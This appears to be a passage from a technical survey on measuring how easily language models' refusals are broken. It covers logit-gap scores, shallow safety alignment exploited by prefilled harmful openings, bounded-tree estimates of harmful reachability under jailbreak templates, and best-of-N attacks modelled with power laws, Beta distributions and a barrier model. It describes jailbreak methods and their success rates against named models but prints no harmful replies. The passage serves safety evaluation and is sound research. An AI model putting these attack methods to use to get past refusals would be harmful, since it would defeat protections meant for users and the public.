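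The odds apply to one fixed prompt, so they are relevant to someone who keeps resending the same request in the hope of sampling a compliant response. An attacker who adds text gives the model a different prompt, which produces a different activation and so a different gap. The attack's success then depends on how quickly the gap shrinks as the text changes, and the gap's starting value doesn't show that.

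Adding one token chosen by Li and Liu's scoring rule narrowed the gap by an average of 2.1 logits on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.8 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. A drop of 2.1 logits divides the odds of refusal by about eight, so six such drops in a row would bring odds of 330,000 to 1 down to about even.

Added text doesn't close the gap at such a steady rate, because each new token changes the effect of the next. Li and Liu compared the reduction in the gap that their score predicted at the original prompt with the actual reduction. The correlation was 0.60 for Gemma, 0.42 for Llama and only 0.11 for Qwen. Even a tester who knows the gap and the predicted effect of each addition can therefore badly misjudge how much text it takes to close the gap.

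The success rates come with three qualifications:

- They pool eight attempts. The best single addition succeeded on 69% of requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 63% for Llama-3.2-1B, so the two models still look alike.
- The judge was lenient. It counted any reply that didn't refuse and stayed on topic, which need not be a harmful answer. Across 13 models the combined attack averaged 76.9%, and Li and Liu estimate that a stricter judge would have put it at about 58%.
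- Small models were easier targets. The rate was 37.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model whose logits they couldn't read, additions found on other models succeeded 5.4% of the time, against 4.0% for a simple baseline, a difference that could be chance. A filter on the replies also stopped most of the successes on the 13 models.

### Whether closing the gap is what breaks a refusal

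If the gap measures something real, attacks that close more of it should succeed more often. Li and Liu tested four kinds of added text on three small models and measured the gap that remained after each. The four were a trivial agreeing word, a random string, text from the older gradient search, and their own text. Their own text left the smallest median gap on all three models, and across the four kinds, a smaller remaining gap went with a higher success rate.

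Li and Liu concede that this is partly a check of internal consistency, because they chose their text for its ability to close the gap. They also point out that the pattern holds for the random string and the agreeing word, which nobody had optimized for that purpose. This helps only a little, because four kinds of attack give four points per model, and a comparison of medians can't show whether the prompts with the smallest remaining gaps were the ones that failed. Li and Liu say that a proper test would need attacks built for an unrelated goal.

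In Li and Liu's larger comparison, averaged over 13 models, one attempt with their text succeeded 31.0% of the time. The older method did equally well, and random text followed by an agreeing phrase reached 31.7%. Their method did better only when each attack got eight attempts, succeeding 76.9% of the time, against 64.7% for the older method and 54.4% for the random text. Li and Liu attribute this to variety, because their eight additions tended to fail on different prompts, while the eight random ones mostly failed on the same prompts. The high success rates over eight attempts therefore depend heavily on having several different attempts, and they are weak evidence that closing the gap further on any one attempt makes it more likely to succeed.

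On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an effective addition also moved the middle-layer activation away from the refusal direction 2.5 times as far as random text did. So the gap is a rough measure of something that happens inside the network before it produces the final scores.

### Two rankings in one paper

An appendix to *Logit-Gap Steering* seems to contradict the main results. According to the appendix, Qwen models have large gaps while Llama models stay between 2 and 4 logits. In the main measurements, Qwen has the smallest median gap, at 1.5, and Llama's is 12.7.

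The two passages use the same name for different measurements. In the appendix, Li and Liu used the logit of a single refusal opening instead of the highest logit on the refusing list. For the complying side, they used the highest logit among the tokens in their own attack texts, which differ from the eight words on the complying list. Using one refusing token can only lower the refusing logit or leave it unchanged, and using tokens selected for their effect on the model may well raise the complying logit. The appendix also covers larger models, from about 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, while the main measurements cover models with 2 billion or fewer.

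These differences are enough to explain the conflict, but the paper doesn't measure the same models both ways, so we can't tell how much comes from the tokens and how much from model size. A smaller discrepancy remains between Qwen2.5-0.5B's average gap of 4.4 on the 100 prompts used to test the word lists and its median gap of 1.5 on all 520 prompts. A few very large gaps could have raised the average, or the 100 prompts could be unrepresentative. Either way, readers need to know the word lists, the prompts and the kind of average to interpret a ranking of model families by "the gap".

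### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

A more basic objection is that one token is too little evidence. The gap can be wide because the model has learned to open with an apology, even if nothing after the opening would stop it from giving a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

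Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time when given 330 harmful instructions. They then took the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, and supplied the start of a refusal for it to continue. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has only learned to produce the first few words of a refusal can therefore look almost as safe as a fully trained one.

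To see whether trained models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of trained and base models at each position in a harmful answer. The two differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. They also tested what happened when they supplied the start of a harmful answer. The trained Llama model's rate of harmful content was near zero without a supplied opening, 42.1% with the first five tokens, and 57.0% with the first 40.

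The gap can be wide even when a model would comply once a harmful answer has begun. Suppose a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of one in a million and every later token a probability of 1, so the whole answer has a probability of one in a million. If the leading refusal token has nearly all the remaining probability, the gap is about 14 logits, as wide as Gemma's. But if the model happens to sample that first token, or an attacker supplies it, the rest of the harmful answer is certain to follow.

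Ordinary training teaches a model little about refusing beyond how to start a refusal. The example replies people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. And when a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon opens every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it never gets a bad rating for what it would have written after a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. A base model already continues a refusal once it has begun, so there is little left to learn from the later tokens, and training mostly changes the first few.

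Qi and colleagues tried to correct this by training the model on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the attacker supplied the first five tokens of the answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when the attacker supplied 40. The model also did better against an attack that adds text only to the prompt, whose success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. This suggests that the depth of refusal also matters when attackers can't write the start of the answer.

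Later models seem to have the same problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that supplying the first 25 tokens of the answer cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% on a range of models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with the deeper kind of training still refused about half the requests, while the ordinary version refused almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training only makes the failure happen later in the answer. They measured refusals by looking for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so some of the answers not counted as refusals may have been harmless.

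Zhang and colleagues' remedy shows that the models could still refuse. They inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, as if a new reply were about to start. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even 500 tokens into the answer. Its training seems to have tied refusing to the beginning of a turn.

Depth can also be measured token by token. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) averages, over 200 unsafe replies, how strongly training suppresses the unsafe token at each position. Its staged training method achieved about three times the total suppression of a standard method. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method, a difference that would not appear in a first-token gap.

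### Following the gap through the reply

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park et al., 2026) applies Li and Liu's idea at every token. It uses longer lists, with 26 refusing and 21 complying phrases, and averages the ten highest logits on each list so that a single token can't determine the result. It also subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive number means that the complying tokens have the higher average. The resulting curve shows when, if ever, the model turns toward refusing.

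The experiment tested three kinds of jailbreak on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful prompts for each of the 12 combinations. How well the curve separated successful attacks from failed ones was measured by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

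| What the tester looks at | AUC, all attacks pooled | AUC, average of the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| First moment the margin turns to refusing | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Average margin over the whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |

In the pooled column, the margin before the first token does worst and a measure covering five tokens does considerably better, which supports the objection to a single-token measure. But pooling mixes easy and hard combinations of model and attack, so a measure can score well partly by reflecting which model and attack were used. Within a given model and attack, the moment of turning is no better than the margin before the first token. Only the average over the whole reply is clearly better, and it is available only once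 the reply is finished, when a judge could read the reply instead.

The results behind these averages also vary widely. For the gradient-based attack, the moment of turning separated successes from failures almost perfectly on Llama (0.987, though from only five successes) and hardly at all on Qwen (0.519). The sign of the margin doesn't reliably show whether a jailbreak succeeded, either. Complying tokens were ahead on average in 92.3% of successful jailbreaks, but also in 49.7% of failed ones.

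Park and colleagues then used the curve to interrupt attacks. Their rule replaces the reply with a standard refusal if the margin has not turned to refusing within five tokens. It lowered the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. All of the reduction came from the two single-message attacks, and the rule stopped none of the successful attacks that built up over several turns.

The rule never interrupted the answer to a plain harmless question, but it did interrupt 46.0% of answers to harmless requests written in the format of an attack. The curve therefore partly reflects the format of the prompt. A stricter version of the rule, which also uses the margin before the first token, reduced the 46.0% to 12.6%, but it lowered the attack success rate by only 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5.

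Both forms of the measure need access that most commercial services don't give. Some services report the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, only 2% to 3% of the refusing tokens that Park and colleagues track appeared among those 20, and the curve calculated from them bore almost no relation to the real one. The word lists are in English. The labels are also uncertain. Two other automated judges agreed with the main one on 84% and 88% of the replies. Two of the researchers rated 240 replies, deliberately including many on which the judges disagreed, and classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant.

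## The probability of harmful answers behind a refusal

Harmful reachability is the total probability of harmful replies to a prompt. It accounts for every reply the model could give, whereas the refusal–affirmation gap describes one step of one reply. Kapoor and colleagues estimate harmful reachability with a method they call bounded continuation analysis.

### What the number means

For a prompt *x*, the harmful reachability within *L* tokens is

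$$H_L(x)=\sum_{y\,:\,J(x,y)=1}p(y\mid x)$$

The sum covers every possible text *y* of *L* tokens that the judge *J* counts as harmful.

If every answer sampled for a prompt has the same probability *p* of being harmful, it takes 1/*p* answers on average to get a harmful one. That is 5 answers when *p* is 0.2 and 500 when *p* is 0.002. Someone who samples ten answers has an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in the first case and a 2% chance in the second.

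An average probability over many prompts can't be converted into an expected number of draws this way. An average of 0.2 could mean that every prompt has a 0.2 probability of producing a harmful answer. It could also mean that 40 prompts in 100 have a probability of 0.5, and so take two draws on average, while the other 60 never produce a harmful answer.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because there are too many texts to check. Even GPT-2, a small, old model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token texts (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

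### Building the bounded tree

Kapoor and colleagues therefore examine only the most probable texts. They took the method from Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), who used it in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* to check for properties such as gender bias and copied text. It works as follows:

1. Get the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply and sort them from highest to lowest.
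2. Keep the top tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, but never keep more than *k* tokens.
3. Do the same after each kept token, and continue until the texts are *L* tokens long. The result is a tree with at most *k<sup>L</sup>* endpoints, or leaves.
4. Have a judge label each leaf as harmful or not.
5. Add up the probabilities of the harmful leaves.

The method assigns the discarded tokens' probability to an outcome called "unknown" rather than scaling up the kept probabilities to sum to 1.

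Suppose a tree is two tokens deep, with two branches per step. The reply starts with "I" with probability 0.70 and with "Here" with probability 0.25, which leaves 0.05 unknown. After "I", the model continues with a refusal (0.85) or an offer to help (0.10). After "Here", it continues with something harmful (0.60) or harmless (0.30). Greedy decoding would show only the refusal. But if the judge counts the offer to help as harmful, the harmful total is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.22, the safe total is 0.67, and the unknown total is 0.11.

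If the judge is right about every leaf, the true harmful reachability in this example is between 0.22 and 0.33, depending on how much of the unknown part is harmful. The tree's result is a lower bound, and the true value can exceed it by at most the unknown total.

The size of the unknown part depends on the settings. If the kept tokens reach the threshold α at every step, a tree *L* tokens deep covers at least α<sup>*L*</sup> of the probability. With α = 0.99 and eight tokens, that is 92%. But the cap *k* can end a step before its tokens reach α, and then this lower bound no longer holds. If the two tokens kept at each step cover only 90% of the probability, an eight-token tree covers 43%.

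Larger trees soon take hours to build and check. With up to 15 branches per step and only five tokens, the tree that Gross and colleagues built for one short prompt to Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states. It took more than six hours to build and about seven more to check. Kapoor and colleagues save time by processing all texts of the same length together, but this doesn't slow the growth in the number of texts.

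### An attacker with several prompts to try

An attacker isn't limited to one prompt. Kapoor and colleagues extend the measure to an attacker who tries the original request and *q* variations of it, a set they write as $X_q$. They take the highest harmful reachability found among those prompts:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(q)=\max_{x\in X_q}H(x)$$

Generative-attack susceptibility (GAS) equals the harmful reachability of the original request when *q* = 0, and it cannot fall as the attacker tries more prompts.

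GAS measures the harmful probability of the best single prompt found, so it matters most to someone who will use that prompt repeatedly. It can be much lower than an attacker's chance of success across several prompts. If 18 variations each have a harmful probability of 0.1, GAS is 0.1, but an attacker who sends each variation once has an 85% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Kapoor and colleagues took the 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, that had drawn no harmful answers under greedy decoding. They put each request into 18 known jailbreak templates, such as role-play and fictional framing.

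| Model | Harmful reachability, original request | Highest over 18 templates | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | about 4 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | about 230 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | about 230 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | about 70 times |

The attack success rate is much less informative about the templates. It was 100% for Mistral and both Qwen models and 76.7% for Llama. The Llama figure is 23 out of 30, so these rates probably come from a subset of 30 requests for which Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers per template, or 1,800 per request. They counted a request as broken if even one answer was harmful. If each answer had only a 0.2% chance of being harmful, 97% of requests would still be counted as broken.

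### Why Mistral and Qwen change places

Mistral's harmful reachability is about fifty times as high as Qwen's on the original requests, but Qwen's is higher with the templates. Resending a plain request should therefore succeed more often on Mistral, though someone with a collection of templates can find a prompt that works more reliably on Qwen. The harmful probability at one prompt doesn't show how fast it rises when the prompt changes. The refusal–affirmation gap has the same limitation.

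The size of the second difference is less certain than that of the first. If the figures are averages over all 100 requests, the difference between 0.907 and 0.782 is more than two standard errors, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain it. But the judge at the leaves was Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models under test, and it may have judged its own reply openings differently from Mistral's. Taking the highest of 18 values also favors whichever template the judge is most likely to get wrong.

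The order changes again with a different attack. Kapoor and colleagues also ran PAIR, an automated attack in which a second language model rewrites the request up to ten times based on the target's answers. With Qwen2.5-7B doing the rewriting, PAIR found a jailbreak in 53.8% of runs against Mistral and 20.3% of runs against Qwen itself. TAP, a similar attack that develops several rewrites in parallel, also broke Mistral about twice as often as Qwen. These are success rates, not probabilities of a harmful answer, so they don't contradict the table. But Qwen's weakness to the 18 templates evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of search, so anyone reporting a safety margin under search has to say which search they used.

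Ordinary rewording can also make a very rare harmful answer common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer at about one in eight million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst paraphrase. The first estimate is shaky because they checked their method against only 10,000 sampled answers per request, too few to confirm so small a probability.

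### How well the tree predicts sampled answers

To test the measure, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with the 18 templates, which gave 540 prompts per model. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt and used a different judge, a classifier built on Mistral-7B, to identify the harmful ones. They then compared the share of harmful answers with the tree's estimate using a rank correlation, where 1 means that both rank the prompts in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

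| Model | Rank correlation | Gain from picking the template with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 | 7.4 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.72 | 4.9 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 2.6 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 6.7 times |

The last column compares the success rate of the tree's top-ranked template for each request with that of a randomly chosen template. Some requests and templates succeed more often overall, which could produce a correlation by itself. Kapoor and colleagues controlled for both in a regression, and higher estimates from the tree were still associated with more harmful answers.

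This is decent evidence that the tree can rank prompts. It is weaker evidence that the probabilities are accurate, because a measure that was always ten times too low would have the same rank correlation. Converting 0.2 to five draws is valid only if the 0.2 is accurate. The comparison also doesn't check the estimates for the original requests, including Mistral's notable 0.211, because all 540 prompts used templates.

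The TAP experiments suggest that the measure sorts prompts only roughly. When Kapoor and colleagues used the tree's estimate instead of the judge's score to decide which rewrites to develop further, the attack found jailbreaks about as often as before. When they also used the estimate to choose the final prompt, the success rate fell sharply. Against a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 73.3% of runs contained a working jailbreak, but the chosen prompt worked in only 31.7% of runs. Chance may account for part of the drop, since a prompt with a high probability of harmful answers can still get a safe one.

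### What an eight-token tree misses

Kapoor and colleagues give their tree settings only for the adaptive attacks: a threshold of 0.99, two branches per step and a length of eight tokens. They describe these as the settings used earlier, so the main results probably come from the same kind of tree.

The tree stops after eight tokens, or about six words. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's refusals averaged about 23 tokens, so the tree covers about a third of a typical refusal. A full-length tree could have more than eight million leaves, compared with 256 at eight tokens. The judge therefore has to decide from the opening whether the answer is harmful. It will miss harm that comes later, and it may count an answer as harmful when it opens helpfully and then declines.

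Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small story-writing model produces toxic stories by drawing more samples from the beginnings that seemed most likely to lead to one. When they chose those beginnings by the toxicity of the text so far, the estimate was off by 50%, because the early text was a poor sign of how the story would end. When they used the model's activations for the early part of each story instead, the error was between 1% and 4%.

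The high values for Qwen also suggest a problem with short trees. A total of 0.906 is possible only if the kept branches contain at least 90.6% of the probability after eight steps, or about 98.8% at each step. Two tokens rarely cover that much of the probability in ordinary text. Gross and colleagues found that Gemma models needed three tokens on average to cover 90%, and that Llama-2 needed more. But two tokens could easily be enough if a template dictates how the answer should begin, as some in Kapoor and colleagues' collection do. In those cases the judge may be scoring little more than the dictated words, and taking the maximum over 18 templates would tend to select such templates.

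At the other end of the scale, the tree can miss rare harmful answers. If the model gives its top token a probability of 0.99 or more, that token alone reaches the threshold and the tree drops every alternative. If a model refused from the first token on 995 times in 1,000, its harmful reachability would be zero even if the other five answers were all harmful. Their probability would be in the unknown part, whose size Kapoor and colleagues don't report, so Llama's 0.002 is best read as a lower bound with an unstated margin of error.

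### Estimating the same probability by sampling

Sampling whole answers avoids the short leaves and the discarded branches. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, drew 1,024 answers to each of the same 100 requests from the same version of Mistral-7B and two other models. From the number of harmful answers, they calculated an upper limit on the true probability of a harmful answer, at a chosen confidence level. If none of the 1,024 answers is harmful, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.3%. Greedy decoding understated the risk for all three models. This supports the view that Mistral's refusals of the plain requests are less secure than they look, though it doesn't confirm the figure of 0.211.

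Finding very rare harmful answers takes far more samples. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

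The ranking of models here also depends on how many times the attacker samples each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples, and to more after that.

With so many samples, even a very good judge can distort the count. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as broken even if every answer were safe. The low figure for Olmo implies that the judge wrongly flagged no more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, so most of Llama's and Qwen's failures are real unless their safe answers are much easier to misjudge.

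To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations so that harmful answers became common, then sampled from the altered model. They corrected for the change by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the alteration made 1,000 times as probable therefore counts as one-thousandth of an answer. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws. Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tried this method with about 1,000 samples on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. Its estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, while those from their own method were off by 14% to 26%. The probabilities, estimated from 10,000 ordinary draws, were between 0.0025 and 0.038. These are somewhat above the average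 of 0.002 from the tree, but the requests and judges were different.

All these probabilities also depend on how the service samples. Lin and colleagues asked only whether a model has any harmful answer at least one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical answer of the same length. For Llama-3.1-8B with its usual sampling settings, a time-limited search found one for 24% of 128 harmful prompts. When the model instead sampled from a fixed number of top tokens at every step, however improbable some of them were, the search found one for more than 90% of the prompts.

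Kapoor and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters. Both Angell and colleagues' shortcut and the tree need access that companies rarely give to their strongest models. Plain sampling needs only permission to send the same prompt many times. But to show with 95% confidence that the probability of a harmful answer is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million sampled answers, none of them harmful, and the result would hold only for that prompt.

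## How many attempts a jailbreak takes

People who use a chat model through a website can't see its probabilities, but they can try again after a refusal. An attacker's query budget is the number of attempts they can make, and ASR@N is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with within N attempts each. The safety margin can then be measured in attempts, for example as the N at which ASR@N reaches 50%.

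### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the way a request was written, sent it, and repeated this with new changes until they got a harmful reply or reached 10,000 attempts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, they got harmful replies to 41% of 159 harmful requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A single attempt with the original wording worked for 0.6%. They checked by hand every reply that the automated judge had flagged.

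Repeated jailbreak attempts succeed partly through luck in sampling. Prompts that had already worked produced harmful replies only about 20% of the time when sent again. Randomly changing the prompt also helped. On three leading models, 500 varied attempts drew harmful replies to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the original wording.

The success rate rose in a regular way, which Hughes and colleagues described with a power law:

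$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)=aN^{-b}$$

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. On this curve, the attack success rate is 62% at 1,000 attempts per request and reaches 95% only at about 3 million.

Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were too low for models with high final success rates. The formula fits the curve but doesn't explain why it has that shape. It also implies that a model will comply with any request given enough attempts, which no finite test can confirm.

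### The Beta model

If every request had the same chance *p* of breaking on each attempt, the share broken within *N* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With *p* at 2.4%, that is 92% within 100 attempts and nearly all within 1,000. Measured curves rise much more slowly because the easy requests break early and the hard ones remain. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty.

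Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with two positive parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). A request with chance *p* survives *N* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

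$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the Beta function. When *N* is large, the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, so a tenfold larger budget divides it by 10<sup>α</sup>. This agrees with the earlier power law at high success rates, where −log(ASR) is almost equal to the unbroken share and *b* plays the part of α.

Two models can have the same average jailbreak success rate on a single attempt but very different safety margins. In the table, that rate is 2.4% in all three cases.

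| Attempts per request | Every request equally hard | Beta(0.5, 20) | Beta(0.2, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 22% | 19% | 15% |
| 100 | 92% | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% | 76% |

The difference comes from the hardest requests. Under Beta(0.5, 20), about 16% of requests have less than one chance in a thousand of breaking on a given attempt. Under Beta(0.2, 8), about 41% do. Breaking half the requests takes about 60 attempts each in the first case and 236 in the second, and breaking 90% takes about 2,000 and 760,000. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes the risk grow quickly, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

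Something similar happened in their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, where one attack changed the text at random and the other used a model trained to write additions to the prompt. In the fitted distributions, the average single-attempt success rate was 15% for the random changes and 27% for the trained attacker. The random changes had overtaken the trained attacker by 15 attempts, and within 1,000 attempts they broke 93% of requests, compared with its 75%.

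### How far the Beta model can forecast

Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They then tried to forecast ASR@1000 from only 100 of those attempts per request. Their best method starts from the measured rate at *n* attempts and uses the Beta model only for the exponent:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

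If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the unbroken 40% should shrink to about 13% by 1,000 attempts.

The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies each request's observed success rate to the larger budget, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a forecast of zero at any budget. The forecasts cover repeated attacks on a fixed list of requests, not the worst query a deployed model will receive.

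Feng and colleagues also suggest reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. For a 95% target, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They based these predictions on 200 attempts per request, so the extrapolations are short.

Longer forecasts are sensitive to small errors in α when α is small, because the formula for the budget raises a ratio to the power 1/α. In the Beta(0.2, 8) case, forecasting the budget for 90% success from the result at 100 attempts gives about 710,000 attempts with α = 0.20 and about 320,000 with α = 0.22.

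### Requests that never break

Under a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of breaking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) questioned this in *Depth, Not Breadth* after attacking three models defended by an instruction to check each request before answering. They disguised 100 requests and sent each one 100 times. This broke 67 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 22 on Qwen2.5-7B and 15 on Gemma-2-9B, so 33% to 85% of the requests never broke, depending on the model.

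They therefore added a group of unbreakable requests to the Beta model, an extension that Feng and colleagues had also described. If a share π of requests can't be broken, the curve levels off at 1 − π:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=(1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\right)$$

Even this version fitted badly. It gave rates of 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% at 100 attempts, while the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, all lower than the rates already measured at 100. Zhang and colleagues attributed the poor fit to two groups among the breakable requests, some that broke on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely did. They drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

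The poor fit is stronger evidence against the Beta model than the unbroken requests are. A request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being broken per attempt has a 90% chance of remaining unbroken after 100 attempts. Under Beta(0.2, 8), about 59% of requests would remain unbroken after 100 attempts, even though none is unbreakable. The poor fit may also be partly due to the fitting method. Zhang and colleagues used the method of moments, which matches a few averages, whereas Feng and colleagues used maximum likelihood, which uses the whole distribution of successes. The original Beta model passed a statistical test in 9 of Feng and colleagues' 12 cases. In the other three, unusually many requests had success rates near 0 or 1.

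The safety margin depends heavily on whether the model would refuse some requests no matter how many times an attacker tried. If it would, extra attempts eventually stop helping. But 100 failures in a row on one request show only that the chance of success per attempt is probably below 3%.

### The barrier model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, borrows a model from physics, where a particle's chance of crossing a barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height. Here, the particle is the model's reply, which has to cross from the safe side to the harmful side. Each request has a fixed barrier *u*. Each random variation of the request adds another barrier *v*, and sampling at temperature *T* gives a harmful reply with probability

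$$p=\min\left(1,\;e^{-u-v/T}\right)$$

If *u* is 2 and *v* is 1, the chance at temperature 1 is *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%. A variation with *v* = 0.2 has an 11% chance. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effect of *v* but doesn't change the effect of *u*, so the first variation's chance falls to 1.8%.

For each request, the values of *v* follow an exponential distribution with rate *r*. A high *r* means most variations add only a small barrier. Across requests, *u* and the logarithm of *r* each follow a normal distribution. The model has five parameters, which Biroli estimated for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the training that turned it into a chat model.

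| Parameter | What it describes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of *u* | Typical fixed barrier | 0.56 | 2.14 |
| Spread of *u* | How much the fixed barrier differs between requests | 0.25 | 1.29 |
| Mean of log *r* | How easily random variations weaken a refusal | 2.03 | −2.09 |
| Spread of log *r* | How much this differs between requests | 0.84 | 1.11 |
| Correlation of *u* and log *r* | Whether requests with high fixed barriers are also the easier ones to weaken | −0.33 | −0.22 |

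Averaging over the variations of one request gives a single effective barrier:

$$E=-\log\left(\text{average } p\right)=u+\log\left(1+\frac{1}{rT}\right)$$

A request with effective barrier *E* takes about *e*<sup>*E*</sup> attempts on average. Training raised the mean of *E* from 0.72 to 4.40, which corresponds to an increase from about 2 attempts to about 81. The standard deviation of *E* after training was 1.76, so a request two standard deviations above the mean would take about 2,750 attempts.

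Models can get the same total protection from different barriers. Gemma-2-9B had a high fixed barrier, and random variations added little to it. Llama-3.1-8B had almost no fixed barrier but a large variable one, so its refusals depended much more on which variation it received. Biroli set the strength of the random variations separately for each model, so the results don't show which model is safer.

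### An exponent that keeps rising

In the barrier model, the effective barriers are roughly normally distributed across requests, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. As the number of attempts *N* grows, the share of requests still unbroken therefore falls increasingly fast relative to any fixed power law, with an exponent that grows roughly with the logarithm of *N*.

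Biroli checked this on the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests. Under the stricter of two judges, the exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.13, ten times as many attempts would cut the share of requests still unbroken by about a quarter. With 0.65, they would cut it by more than three-quarters. The barrier model, fitted to data with at most 100 variations per request, gave exponents of 0.13 and 0.63 at the same two points. Hughes and colleagues' power law, fitted to the same range, stayed between 0.13 and 0.28.

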